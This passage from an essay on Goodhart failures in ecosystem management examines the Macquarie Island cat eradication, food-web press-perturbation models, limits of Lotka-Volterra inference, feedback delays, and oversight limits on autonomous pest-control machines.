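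The cats were also eating seabirds, about 60,000 a year by an estimate from the 1970s. Hunters killed the last cat in 2000. Rabbits then multiplied quickly and again damaged vegetation across the island. *Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) attributes this to the removal of the cats and puts the cost of further action at more than A$24 million.

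If they were right, this was causal Goodhart. Removing all the cats did not make the island healthy, because the cats had been keeping down another pest, rabbits. But the removal did achieve part of the goal. By May 2000 grey petrels were breeding on the island again after more than 80 years, and other petrels soon began to return. The managers had also noted in their 1996 plan that rabbits might increase, and had budgeted for more virus.

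### How much of the damage came from removing the cats

Dowding, Murphy and colleagues, in *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, argued that removing the cats was not the only cause of the increase in rabbits. They pointed out that the supply of virus had become irregular in 1999, just as the cats were disappearing. The manufacturer made its last batch in October 2000. That batch expired in 2002, but rangers used it over smaller and smaller areas until 2006. Two decades of regrowth had also given the rabbits plenty to eat, and warm autumns may have helped their young survive.

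They also doubted that cats had ever controlled the rabbits. Rabbits had established themselves on an island full of cats, and had reached high numbers before 1978 with cats still present. Bergstrom's team had calculated that the cats could eat 4,000 to 13,700 rabbits, most or all of those on the island. But a female rabbit there produced about 19 young in a breeding season, so 2,000 surviving females could have replaced such losses several times over.

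Bergstrom and her co-authors replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited*. They argued that cats still had huge seabird colonies to feed on when the first rabbits arrived, but that by 1997 rabbits were the cats' main food. They also fitted a new statistical model to data from 1991 to 2006, including the number of rabbits that rangers had hit each year with virus-soaked pellets. The model attributed about 20,000 or 40,000 extra rabbits to the removal of the cats, depending on which of two sets of population estimates was used.

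They described the effect of the virus as small in the first version, and it was not statistically significant in the second. The first result is less convincing than it sounds, because they call the effect of a single hit small. The absence of cats raised the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers by 0.165, and each hit lowered it by 0.00034, so about 485 hits in a year would cancel the effect of losing the cats. The scale on the team's chart of yearly hits runs to 1,600.

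A deeper problem is that the cats and the virus, which both controlled the rabbits, disappeared at almost the same time. Bergstrom and colleagues assumed that the virus had almost no effect from 2003, after the last batch had expired, and the island had no cats by then. They acknowledged that they could not estimate how the cats and the virus had interacted, because they had no data from a period with neither. Such a period began when the virus ran out in 2006. Rabbit numbers were falling again by 2008 and 2009, perhaps because the rabbits had eaten most of their food.

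In *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species eradication in the sub-Antarctic*, Springer (2016) sided with Dowding's team, but he was a member of it and worked for the agency that had removed the cats. Removing the cats probably contributed to the damage, but the data don't show how much.

### Cats, rats and seabirds in a small model

A model with three species shows how removing a predator can harm the very animals it eats. Cats kill seabirds and rats, and rats eat the seabirds' eggs and chicks. One unit of cats directly lowers seabird numbers by *a* and rat numbers by *b*, and one unit of rats lowers seabird numbers by *c*. Each population also limits its own growth at a rate of one, so

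rate of change of rats = *r* − rats − *b* × cats

rate of change of seabirds = *s* − seabirds − *a* × cats − *c* × rats,

where *r* and *s* are constants. In the long run both rates are zero. Removing one unit of cats then adds *b* units of rats. The seabirds gain *a* from the missing cats and lose *bc* to the extra rats, so they benefit only if *a* is greater than *bc*.

Suppose *a* is 0.3 and *b* is 0.8. If *c* is 0.3, the seabirds gain 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06. If *c* is 0.5, they lose 0.10. The table shows how seabird numbers change over time in the two cases. One unit of time is the time a population takes to recover about 63% of the way from a disturbance when nothing else changes.

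| Time since the cats were removed | Change in seabirds if *c* = 0.3 | Change in seabirds if *c* = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| 1 | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| 2 | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| 5 | +0.07 | −0.09 |
| Long run | +0.06 | −0.10 |

At first the seabirds increase in both cases, because the rats need time to multiply. A manager who counted the seabirds only at time 0.5 would conclude that the removal had worked, and could hardly tell the two cases apart.

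The break-even value of *c* is 0.375. If field studies estimate *c* at 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1, they leave little doubt that rats harm seabirds. But removing the cats has a 23% chance of harming the seabirds, even if *a* and *b* are known exactly. If *a* and *b* also have standard errors of 0.1, the chance is about one in three. The chance is this high because the net effect is a small difference between two larger quantities, and the errors in both carry over to it.

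When removing cats reduces seabirds instead of increasing them, an optimizer with greater reach does more harm. With *c* at 0.5, removing half a unit of cats reduces seabirds by 0.05 units, removing the whole unit reduces them by 0.10, and removing the whole unit on each of 20 such islands reduces them by 2 in total. An optimizer judged by the number of cats would keep removing them, since that number falls as planned on every island. More search power might not help even if the objective were the predicted gain in seabirds, because a wide search would favour islands where the optimizer had underestimated *c*.

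### Removing several pests at once

Reach can also prevent the failure if it lets the manager control more species. If the manager removes the rats along with the cats, the seabirds gain *a* for each unit of cats removed and *c* for each unit of rats removed. Both terms are positive, so the seabirds benefit whether or not *a* is greater than *bc*.

The Tasmania Parks and Wildlife Service later removed the rabbits, rats and mice from Macquarie Island in one operation. Bergstrom's team had suggested that a broader programme might have worked better than a step-by-step one. Dowding's team replied that nobody could have carried out a broader programme when the cat eradication began. According to Springer, who managed the later project, the largest island anyone had cleared of ship rats when planning started was 1,000 hectares, less than a tenth the size of Macquarie.

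The first attempt, in 2010, failed because of bad weather after helicopters had spread poisoned bait over about 8% of the island. As the planners had expected, the bait also indirectly endangered skuas and giant petrels, which scavenge dead animals. Before trying again, the team released a different rabbit virus in February 2011. It killed an estimated 80–90% of the rabbits, early enough for most of the carcasses to disappear before the helicopters returned. Searchers found 0.11 carcasses per baited hectare in 2011, down from 0.93 in 2010, although they searched more intensively and the helicopters had baited the whole island twice.

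Hunters with dogs then found only 13 more rabbits, and the agency declared the island free of all three pests in 2014. Ten years later, the Australian Antarctic Division's *Macquarie Island's astounding recovery, ten years on from rats, mice and rabbits* described tussock grass twice a man's height on slopes that rabbits had stripped. The scavenging birds were also returning to their former numbers.

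The planners had recognized that the bait could harm scavengers when they ate the carcasses of baited animals, and had found a way to reduce that harm. This was easier than predicting the cats' effect on the vegetation, because the chain of events was short and each step was quick and visible.

### Longer chains

Ecologists call a lasting change of this kind a press perturbation, in contrast to a single disturbance from which the system can recover. Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, give the general formula for a small press on an ecosystem at a stable equilibrium:

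long-run effect = −**J**⁻¹**K**.

The matrix **J** lists how each species' growth responds to its own abundance and to that of every other species. **K** lists the direct effects of the action. In the model of cats, rats and seabirds, removing one unit of cats has direct effects of *b* on the rats and *a* on the seabirds. The matrix −**J**⁻¹ has the rows (1, 0) and (−*c*, 1). Multiplying −**J**⁻¹ by **K** gives *b* for the rats and *a* − *bc* for the seabirds, as before.

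With more species, the inverse matrix combines all the chains of interaction from the action to a species. If every species limits itself at a rate of one and the links are weak enough, each chain contributes the product of its link strengths. Some products are positive and others negative, so the sign of the total can depend on small differences between them.

Inverting the interaction matrix can also magnify errors. *Local sign stability and its implications for spectra of sparse random graphs* (2023) shows that equilibrium abundances become extremely sensitive when the matrix is close to having no inverse. Suppose two rodents compete and each unit of one lowers the other by *k*. Helping one by a single unit then raises its numbers by 1/(1 − *k*²). This is 5.3 if *k* is 0.9 and 10.3 if *k* is 0.95, so an error of about 5% in *k* roughly doubles the predicted response.

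In *The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived Through Perturbation Experiments*, Yodzis (1988) found that when ecologists know the size of each direct interaction only to within a factor of ten, the long-term results of a press are "highly indeterminate", both in whether a species increases or decreases and in which interactions have the largest effects. In the seabird example, *c* could then lie anywhere between 0.1 and 1, and the net effect anywhere between +0.22 and −0.50. Yodzis also warned that short-term observations of a press are not useful for estimating its long-term effects, so the manager who counts seabirds too soon may misjudge them.

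Knowing that an ecosystem is stable is also not enough to tell whether removing a predator will help or harm. *Linear response in generalized Lotka-Volterra systems with a finite number of species* (Katayama and Ito, 2026) derives limits on how a disturbance can grow, fade or oscillate, and checks them on 232 food-web models. Such limits concern how a system returns to equilibrium. Both versions of the seabird model return to equilibrium at the same long-run rate, but removing the cats helps in one and harms in the other.

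Aufderheide and colleagues are more hopeful, because not every species needs equally precise measurement. In their simulated food webs, it was most important to measure the death and predation rates of long-lived top predators with varied diets. They also compared a model of Gatun Lake in Panama with what happened after people introduced the peacock bass, a predatory fish. The model correctly predicted the direction of change for nine of 12 groups of species.

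The model made two predictions that the researchers considered counterintuitive, that black terns and a group of small fish would benefit, and both were wrong. Its third error was missing the one counterintuitive change in the real lake, an increase in a native cichlid. Ordinary ecological reasoning would therefore have been enough to make the predictions the model got right. However, the researchers had estimated the model's parameters from simple scaling rules, and better measurements might have corrected the errors.

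### What 110 microcosms could not settle

*Ecosystem models cannot predict the consequences of conservation decisions* (Lubiana Botelho, Jeynes Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested whether good data on abundance are enough to choose an intervention. It used existing records from 110 microcosms, small laboratory ecosystems that each held three to five species of single-celled ciliates. The records included estimates of every species' abundance from video samples on each of 19 days, which is better data than most field managers get.

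The researchers described each microcosm with generalised Lotka–Volterra equations, in which each species has its own growth rate and every other species raises or lowers that rate in proportion to its abundance. The equations require 15 parameters for three species and 35 for five, including the starting abundances. A computer searched from many random starting points until it found 500 sets of parameters for each microcosm that fitted the data about equally well.

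The researchers first tested how well the models could forecast. They fitted the models to the first 18 days and used them to predict the last day. None of the 50 best models for any microcosm predicted every species to within 25%, and the models did no better than assuming that populations would stay the same as the day before. But that assumption is hard to beat if populations change little in a day, and a model with poor forecasts can still lead to a good decision, as the fishing-quota example showed.

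The second test therefore mattered more. The researchers simulated a lasting reduction in the growth of one species and compared the other species' abundance three days later with and without that reduction. They called a prediction unambiguous if at least 85% of the 500 models agreed on whether a species would become more or less abundant. The predictions were ambiguous for 91% of the simulated perturbations.

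The models also differed in how the species were related. Whether two species competed, helped each other, or were predator and prey was clear in fewer than 1% of cases. The models produced similar fitted curves from food webs with different structures.

Nobody carried out these interventions in the microcosms, so the second test measured only whether the models agreed, and five hundred models could agree and all be wrong. An ambiguous prediction may still be useful. With *c* estimated at 0.3 ± 0.1, only 77% of plausible models would predict that removing the cats helps the seabirds. That counts as ambiguous under the 85% rule, but a manager who cared only about the average result would still remove the cats. The study shows that abundance data left the models very uncertain, but it doesn't show that every decision based on those models would be bad.

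### Would real ecosystems be easier?

The study's microcosms may be unusually hard to model, because ciliates in a small vessel affect each other strongly and each microcosm provided only one short record. Lubiana Botelho and colleagues anticipated this objection and answered that real ecosystems are harder in every respect. Real ecosystems contain hundreds of species in varied and changing surroundings, and managers have data on only a few of those species.

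The study's fitting procedure allowed any interaction to be positive or negative, but field managers already know the direction of some interactions. On Macquarie Island, they knew without abundance records that cats eat rabbits and rabbits eat grass. That knowledge would rule out many of the 500 models, but it wouldn't remove the difficulty. In the seabird model, the direction of every link is known, and the net effect still depends on how strong the links are.

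A large ensemble of models may do better than a single one, since it makes uncertainty visible and can keep a manager from trusting one model that happens to fit the data well. *Unlocking ensemble ecosystem modelling for large and complex networks* (2023) describes a method for ecosystems with little data. The method generates many Lotka–Volterra models and keeps those in which all the species can coexist and the ecosystem is stable. *Beyond data* (2025) combines these two conditions with abundance records for a simulated network of foxes, rabbits, small mammals and vegetation. The models in an ensemble can still disagree, and that was the main finding of the microcosm study, which used 500 models per ecosystem.

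The conditions reduce the uncertainty only if they rule out wrong models. Coexistence and stability don't rule out either version of the seabird model, since both versions can satisfy them. They may also be false on a real island where a species is dying out. *Ecosystem knowledge should replace coexistence and stability assumptions in ecological network modelling* (2024) argues for using knowledge of the particular ecosystem instead. For example, a record of how seabirds fared on a similar island with rats but no cats would be evidence about *c*.

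More frequent counts would help only up to a point. Castro, Vida and colleagues (2025), in *Scarce Data, Noisy Inferences, and Overfitting*, estimate that the curve of one species' abundance over time contains at most about five independent pieces of information, however often anyone measures it. Ten species would then provide at most about 50, while the simplest Lotka–Volterra model of them has 110 parameters. The researchers also simulated communities with known interactions, added noise and fitted models by Bayesian inference, which makes full use of the data. The fitted models matched the data well but were often compatible with interactions of the wrong sign. The estimate of five is a rule of thumb, and the researchers accept that data that were plentiful and precise enough could in principle identify the parameters.

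### What an optimizer would have to disturb

A more capable optimizer would probably avoid some failures, because it would know more about diets, compare more kinds of model and notice indirect effects through rabbits or rats that a hurried planner might miss. But it couldn't extract information that the records don't contain. As with the fishing quotas, it would need data from a place where somebody has changed the number of cats or the relevant links in the food web.

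Experiments supply such data, and smaller ones seem safer but give a weaker signal. Suppose a survey measures seabirds with an error of 0.05 units. In the long run, removing a full unit of cats changes seabird numbers by either +0.06 or −0.10, a difference of more than three times the error. Removing a tenth of a unit shrinks the difference to 0.016, so the optimizer would have to average 100 independent surveys to distinguish the two cases equally well.

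A small experiment can also miss effects that a large one would trigger. Dowding's team cites field studies from dry parts of Australia in which predators limited rabbit numbers while rabbits were scarce, but could no longer do so once the rabbits had reached higher densities. A trial that removed a few cats might leave the rabbits below that threshold, and an eradication could push them past it. The inverse-matrix formula has the same limitation, because it is valid only for reasonably small disturbances.

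The choice of experiment matters more than its size. An optimizer unsure about *c* could remove rats from fenced plots and leave the cats alone. Removing one unit of rats would raise seabird numbers by 0.3 or 0.5, depending on the true value of *c*, so the birds would benefit either way. But to measure *b*, the optimizer would have to reduce cat numbers somewhere and wait for the rats to respond. Mapping every net effect among ten species would take ten separate press experiments, each lasting long enough for the indirect effects to appear.

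Ideally the optimizer would repeat each experiment in several similar places and leave others undisturbed, but this is rarely possible with whole ecosystems. *Large-Scale Perturbations* (Carpenter, 1990) discusses statistical methods for experiments without replicates, including comparisons between alternative models. These methods cannot separate the effects of two causes that changed together, as the cats and the virus did.

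The safest action may also be the least informative. Removing rabbits, rats and mice from Macquarie Island together avoided the risk that one pest would replace another, but it also made it impossible to tell from the recovery how much damage each had been doing. Removing them one at a time, with years of surveys in between, would have revealed more about the food web, but it would have risked another surge in pests like the one that followed the removal of the cats.

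## Acting faster than an ecosystem can be measured

A program that adjusts an ecosystem every week leaves ecologists no time to observe the effect of each change before the next one. According to the European Union's *State of nature*, the Birds and Habitats Directives require member states to assess the condition of their wildlife and habitats every six years. A program that adjusted water levels or grazing on protected land once a week would make about 312 changes between one assessment and the next.

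### How old the measurements are

Reporting adds more delay. Member states had until 31 July 2025 to submit their results for 2019–2024, and many were late, according to *How countries report on wildlife and nature*, by the hunting federation FACE. The combined European report is due in 2027. By then, a count from early 2019 will be about eight years old, and a program that makes weekly decisions will have made more than 400 since the count. The United Kingdom still follows the six-year cycle, and JNCC published *Habitats Regulations Reporting for the period 2019 to 2024* in January 2026.

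Wardens often count birds or plants between official assessments, so the figure of 312 applies to a program that relies on those assessments alone. An annual bird count would leave 52 weekly decisions between measurements, and a monthly water sample would leave about four.

Even a perfect survey would miss effects that have not happened yet. *Ongoing over-exploitation and delayed responses to environmental change* (Cornford, Spooner and colleagues, 2023) tested which delays best explained the trends of 1,751 bird and mammal populations. For changes in land use, the best-fitting delay was three years for birds and nine for mammals. For warming, it was 14 years for birds and 45 for mammals. The direction of the estimated effect could also change with the assumed delay, so assuming the wrong one might lead a program to treat a harmful change as beneficial.

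Some delays are much longer. When people destroy most of a habitat, the rest may hold more species than it can support. The surplus species die out gradually, and ecologists call the losses still to come an extinction debt. Halley, Monokrousos and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamics of extinction debt across five taxonomic groups*, fitted a model of this process to 385 observations from 43 studies. For birds in a remnant of 10 km², they estimated that the first extinction comes within ten years, but half of the debt remains after 351 years. In a remnant of 1,000 km², the first extinction takes about 32 years by their estimate.

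The table compares some of these delays with a weekly program. The two delays for organic farming come from *Time lags in environmental governance* (Hocherman, Trop and Ghermandi, 2025), a review of 101 publications.

| Response | Delay | Weekly decisions in that time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bird numbers respond to a change in land use | 3 years | 156 |
| Mammal numbers respond to a change in land use | 9 years | 468 |
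| Butterflies gradually increase after a switch to organic farming | 25 years | 1,300 |
| Plant species gradually increase after a switch to organic farming | 30 years | 1,560 |
| Half of the bird extinction debt plays out in a 10 km² remnant | 351 years | about 18,000 |

A program that cleared the forest around such a remnant could pass its first assessment because the remnant had not yet lost any bird species. *The rate of species extinction in declining or fragmented ecological communities* suggests, as a more speculative conclusion, that the first extinctions after today's population losses may go undetected even though much larger losses will follow.

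Short-lived species can provide earlier feedback, but measuring them doesn't replace measuring the others. *Habitat fragmentation causes immediate and time-delayed biodiversity loss at different trophic levels* found signs of an extinction debt among long-lived plants in 147 remnants of European grassland, but none among short-lived butterflies, over about 40 years. Early feedback can also be misleading. Hocherman and colleagues cite citrus orchards where some bat populations changed in one direction during the switch to organic farming and in the opposite direction once it was complete.

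### How much correction a delay allows

Let *x* be the gap between an ecosystem's present state and its target, such as the number of breeding pairs missing from a marsh. A controller corrects the gap in proportion to its latest measurement, which is τ years old:

*x*′(*t*) = −*k*·*x*(*t* − τ).

Here *x*′ is the rate at which the gap changes, and *k* is the share of the measured gap that the controller corrects per year. The gap would shrink smoothly for any *k* if there were no delay, but the delay makes the controller keep correcting a gap it has already closed, so it overshoots the target.

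*Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the limits for *k* = 1, which apply to any rate if time is measured in units of 1/*k*. If *k*τ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37, the gap between the ecosystem and its target can close without oscillating. Between 1/e and π/2, or about 1.57, the ecosystem swings back and forth across the target but the swings die out, while above π/2 the swings grow.

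Each limit comes from substituting a trial solution into the equation. A steady swing, *x* = cos(*kt*), satisfies the equation only if the delay is a quarter of the swing's period, or *k*τ = π/2. A smooth decline, *x* = e^(−μ*t*), requires *k* = μe^(−μτ). The right-hand side is largest when μ = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ), so no smooth decline exists if *k*τ is greater than 1/e.

With a delay of six years, the controller can correct at most about 26% of the gap per year without causing growing oscillations, and at most about 6% without causing any. At the 26% limit, each oscillation lasts 24 years, or four assessment cycles.

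Suppose instead that the controller corrects the equivalent of the whole measured gap every week, so that *k* is 52 per year. The delay must then stay under about 11 days for stability, and under about 2.6 days to avoid oscillation. A program that also acted weekly, but corrected only 0.1% of the gap each time, would be stable and would not oscillate even with a six-year delay. The risk depends on how much the controller corrects before the effect shows up in its measurements.

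An official assessment differs slightly because it provides one new figure every six years. Suppose the figure arrives immediately, and each week the program corrects a fixed share of the reported gap without tracking the corrections it has already made. The table starts with a gap of 100, and negative numbers mean that the ecosystem has overshot the target.

| Share corrected each week | After 6 years | After 12 years | After 18 years |
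| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 69 | 47 | 33 |
| 0.32% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | −56 | 31 | −18 |
| 1% | −212 | 449 | −953 |

After 312 corrections of 1%, the program has made more than three times the change the ecosystem needed. The swings grow whenever the weekly correction exceeds 2/312, or 0.64%, which is about 33% per year.

Real delays are rarely a single fixed number. Some birds may return to a restored marsh in the first spring and others years later. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that a loop that is stable with a single delay is also stable with a spread of delays that has the same average. The limits above are therefore cautious for gradual responses. The proof does not cover the assessment cycle in the table, where the data grow steadily older until a new assessment replaces them. The data are three years old on average. A fixed three-year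 delay would permit a rate of 52% per year, but the actual limit is 33%.

The equation also leaves out the ecosystem's own recovery. If a disturbed marsh returns to the target by itself faster than the controller corrects it, the system is stable however long the delay. The limits therefore matter most for ecosystems that recover slowly or have stopped recovering.

### Why speed is not a fifth mechanism

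The controller in the table targets the right quantity but overshoots because its information about that quantity is old, so the overshoot is not a Goodhart failure. Speed contributes to Goodhart failures when the program also has a flawed proxy, because a faster program can accumulate more extremal and causal errors before a measurement of the goal reveals them.

A hypothetical marsh shows the difference. Its managers want rare plants to thrive but reward a program for the number of ducks. Raising the water level by up to 30 centimetres helps both, but raising it further attracts more ducks and drowns the plants. The program raises the water one centimetre at a time, and the managers survey the plants every six years.

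| One centimetre every | Water level at the first survey after the limit | Excess over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week | 312 cm | 282 cm |
| Month | 72 cm | 42 cm |
| Year | 36 cm | 6 cm |

The failure is extremal at every speed. Even the slowest program passes the limit, and its earlier surveys show no problem because the plants are still improving. Going slowly helps because the first bad survey comes when the water is only slightly too high. If the plants can recover from 6 centimetres of excess water but not from 282, the program's speed determines whether they survive.

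The same reasoning applies to causal errors. If the program scattered grain to attract ducks, the count could rise because ducks left the neighbouring marshes, even though the habitat had not improved. A faster program would scatter more grain before anyone checked those marshes.

A fast program also gets fewer rounds of new feedback for the same amount of change. New feedback helped in the reward-model experiments and in CAPTAIN's simulated landscapes, but no field study has compared a fast and a slow optimizer in the same kind of ecosystem.

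Besides letting errors accumulate, speed can itself cause an ecosystem to collapse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes rate-induced tipping, in which an ecosystem collapses into another state because conditions change faster than it can follow. For instance, marsh plants may spread uphill quickly enough to survive a slow rise in water, but the same total rise within a year could drown them. This still fits the definition of extremal Goodhart, because a relation that held for slow changes fails for fast ones.

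### When fast action prevents a collapse

Speed can also protect an ecosystem. A population of ten invasive animals that doubles every year will number 640 after six years, so waiting for the next assessment could make an easy removal impossible. According to Hocherman and colleagues, fishery simulations show that the longer managers delay, the larger and longer the catch reductions needed to rebuild a stock.

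Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, examined how late managers can act and still avert a regime shift, an abrupt and lasting change in an ecosystem. In their model, large predatory fish eat smaller fish, which eat the predators' young, and either group can dominate. Heavy angling can let the smaller fish become dominant, and so can clearing the shoreline, because fallen trees in shallow water shelter the young predators.

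Managers can stop angling quickly, but a cleared shoreline recovers only gradually. In the model described in Environmental Research Web's *Spotting early warnings of ecosystem collapse* (2009), this difference meant that a cut in fishing could still prevent a permanent change ten years into the shift, while shoreline restoration had to begin at least 45 years before the shift started. A program that could reduce fishing within days would have had a real advantage in this model, but only against the cause that managers could change quickly.

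*Indicators of regime shifts in ecological systems* (Contamin and Ellison, 2009) separates the speed of the managers from the speed of the ecosystem. It uses a model of Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, in which phosphorus eventually turns clear water green with algae. The phosphorus comes either directly from industry or from fertilized soil, which releases it slowly. The slowest simulated managers wait ten years and then take 50 years to halve the inputs. The fastest begin immediately and end the inputs within two years.

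When the phosphorus came from soil, the fastest managers had to begin at least 35 years before the shift to prevent it, and the slowest at least 70. (The paper's abstract gives 20 years as the minimum for keeping the risk below 5% with rapid, intensive management.) Faster management halved the necessary lead time but could not eliminate it, because the soil kept releasing phosphorus after the farmers had stopped adding any. When the phosphorus came from industrial pipes, even the slowest managers succeeded if they began 30 years ahead.

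In both models, the fast action that helped was reducing a harmful pressure. This is usually safer than pushing a proxy higher because it moves the ecosystem back towards conditions people have observed. It can still go wrong, since removing a predator, for example, may allow another pest to take its place.

Missing the deadline does not always make the loss permanent. *The importance of transient social dynamics for restoring ecosystems* (2020) argues that a regime shift is more like a slippery slope than a brink, and that managers can even reverse it. In its lake model, policy delays and slow implementation could strongly affect how long restoration took, which strengthens the case for a quick response.

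### What an early warning can show

A fast response needs a warning that arrives in time. Most proposed warnings rely on critical slowing down, in which an ecosystem close to a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances. Successive measurements of the ecosystem then become more alike, while the measurements as a whole vary more widely.

Infrequent monitoring can miss this entirely. In the simplest model, the correlation between measurements taken a time *s* apart is e^(−*s*/*r*), where *r* is the recovery time. If *r* rises from one month to one year as a lake approaches collapse, the correlation between monthly measurements rises from 0.37 to 0.92, which someone with a long enough record could notice. The correlation between measurements six years apart rises only from practically zero to 0.002.

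Even frequent measurements may not give enough warning. Biggs and colleagues found that large increases in the indicators came only once the shift had begun, often too late to stop it. In Contamin and Ellison's lake, the release of phosphorus from the sediment drives the shift. When the phosphorus came from farming, this release reached 0.1% of its maximum 60 years before the shift and 1% of its maximum 22 years before. Managers who detected the release at 0.1% could prevent the shift only if they responded fast, and at 1% even the fastest response would have been too late.

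Natural variation also makes the signal harder to detect. The six indicators that Contamin and Ellison tested lost power as the water's phosphorus content varied more for other reasons. Lowering the alarm threshold would catch more shifts but produce more false alarms, and a program that reacted strongly to every alarm would itself disturb the lake.

Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes add that similar signals can precede harmless changes, while some collapses produce no slowing down. Rate-induced tipping is one of these, so a program that changes an ecosystem very quickly may cause the kind of collapse that these indicators are least able to predict. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* reports the result stated in its title.

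*Turning back from the brink* (2010), the Stockholm Resilience Centre's summary of the study by Biggs and colleagues, therefore advises against trial and error in which managers wait for evidence of damage before responding. This conflicts with the earlier argument for learning from experiments, unless the experiments are small and reversible.

### Using a model to make up for the delay

The programs in the delay calculation performed badly in part because they did not account for their own recent actions. A better program would take the last measured gap, subtract the predicted effect of everything it has done since, and correct only what remains. If the prediction is exact and nothing else changes, this removes the effect of the delay, so the program can act at any speed without overshooting.

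The prediction can be imperfect. Suppose each action has *a* times the effect that the model predicts. A fast program acts until the predicted gap is zero, then waits for the next assessment, which shows a real gap of (1 − *a*) times the old one. If *a* is 1.2, the program overshoots by 20% of the gap in the first cycle and by less after that. The gap shrinks from one assessment to the next as long as *a* is between 0 and 2. Its size no longer depends on how quickly the program acted, so an accurate model can remove a failure that speed would otherwise cause.

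That protection disappears if the model has the direction of an effect wrong, which can easily happen in a food web. With *a* = −0.5, a fast program increases the actual gap by 50% in six years. A program that uses the same model but closes the predicted gap at 6% per year increases the actual gap by about 15% in that time. The next assessment could reveal the error in either case and allow the model to be corrected, but the slower program would have less damage to repair.

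The model also has to predict what would have happened without the program, including droughts, diseases and natural population cycles. *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* (Petchey, Pontarp and colleagues, 2015) discusses a plankton community from the Baltic Sea that researchers kept in a laboratory for about eight years. They sampled it 690 times, yet could predict its populations only 15 to 30 days ahead, which is at most about a seventieth of a six-year assessment cycle. The predictions failed beyond that because the community's dynamics were chaotic and small errors in the starting numbers grew rapidly.

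Plankton reproduce within days, so a forest might remain predictable for much longer. Broad quantities can also be easier to forecast than individual species. In Petchey and colleagues' simulation of evolving competitors, forecasts of total biomass stayed useful for longer than forecasts of one species' abundance. When the simulated species did not evolve, the two were about equally predictable. Total biomass is a likely proxy for an optimizer, while the survival of a particular species is a likely goal. The program could still forecast the proxy accurately years after its forecast of the goal had become useless.

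There is little evidence on how well ecological forecasts perform over several years. *Increased adoption of best practices in ecological forecasting enables comparisons of forecastability* (Lewis, Woelmer and colleagues) reviewed 178 papers with forecasts of up to ten years. It could compare accuracy only over one to seven days, the range that most papers with a suitable measure of accuracy used, and accuracy declined even within that week. Only 45% of the papers included uncertainty in their forecasts, and a program would need uncertainty estimates to determine when to slow down.

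### What better sensors can shorten

The total delay is mainly the time an ecosystem takes to respond plus the time people take to measure the response. Sensors can shorten only the measurement time. Satellites such as Europe's Sentinel-2 pair pass over the same land every few days. Microphones can record birds and frogs continuously. Environmental DNA, the genetic traces organisms leave in water or soil, can show which species are present without anyone seeing them, though a laboratory must first process the sample.

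The benefit depends on whether the measurement delay or the ecological delay is longer. The table adds a six-year measurement delay to two of the ecological delays above and applies the stability limit. It treats each ecological delay as a fixed interval, which overstates the danger when an ecosystem responds gradually.

| Response | Highest stable correction with six-year measurement delay | With immediate measurement |
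| --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, 3-year ecological delay | 17% of the gap per year | 52% |
| Plants, 30-year ecological delay | 4.4% of the gap per year | 5.2% |

Immediate measurement triples the safe rate of correction for the birds but makes little difference for the plants, because the program still has to wait for the plants to respond. An extinction debt is even harder to manage, because environmental DNA from an isolated forest could confirm every week that a bird species is still there even though it is already doomed.

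Frequent measurement also changes what a program can optimize. A satellite can show within days that a meadow has become greener, fast enough to guide weekly corrections within the 11-day limit. But greenness is a proxy, and fertilizer increases it while helping grasses crowd out orchids. If the program receives a greenness reading every five days and an orchid count every six years, almost all of its feedback will concern greenness. Better sensors would then stabilize control of the proxy without protecting the goal. Managers could avoid this by using the fast measurements as alarms that stop the program, while still judging its success by the slower surveys.

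### Machines that already act in the field

Existing field machines make quick decisions, but people keep most of them within narrow limits. For example, developers at Queensland University of Technology designed the first version of their Great Barrier Reef starfish robot, announced in 2015, to recognise crown-of-thorns starfish and inject them without a person approving each injection. If the software's identification was uncertain, the robot would take a photograph for someone to check later, and the developers would use the answer to improve its recognition.

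The Felixer, an Australian device that poisons feral cats and foxes, also fires without a person approving each shot. Its sensors assess the shape and movement of a passing animal. If the animal appears to be a target, the device sprays its fur with poisonous gel, which the animal swallows while grooming. Operators can first run the device in a camera-only mode to see which animals it would have sprayed, and they can review its photographs afterwards. It carries a limited number of doses, so it cannot keep spraying indefinitely unless a person refills it.

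By contrast, the cameras on Floreana and the mangrove drones in Abu Dhabi work under human direction. None of these machines sets its own ecological objective or switches between kinds of intervention, as a general ecosystem optimizer might.

Approval and photographs mainly guard against attacks on the wrong animal. A ranger who approved every shot could confirm that each target was a cat and still miss an increase in rabbits. The number of starfish injected or cats sprayed is a proxy for living coral or surviving native mammals. Checking the outcome requires surveying the coral or mammals at treated sites and similar untreated ones, over a period long enough for them to respond.

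Managers could tie the machines' supplies to these surveys. A fleet might receive enough poison for one season, then no more until ecologists had counted the native mammals and the rabbits. The machines could still respond to a cat within a second, but the supply would limit how much they could change the ecosystem between surveys. Managers might set a much higher limit for a newly arrived predator, because waiting one breeding season could let it spread beyond control.
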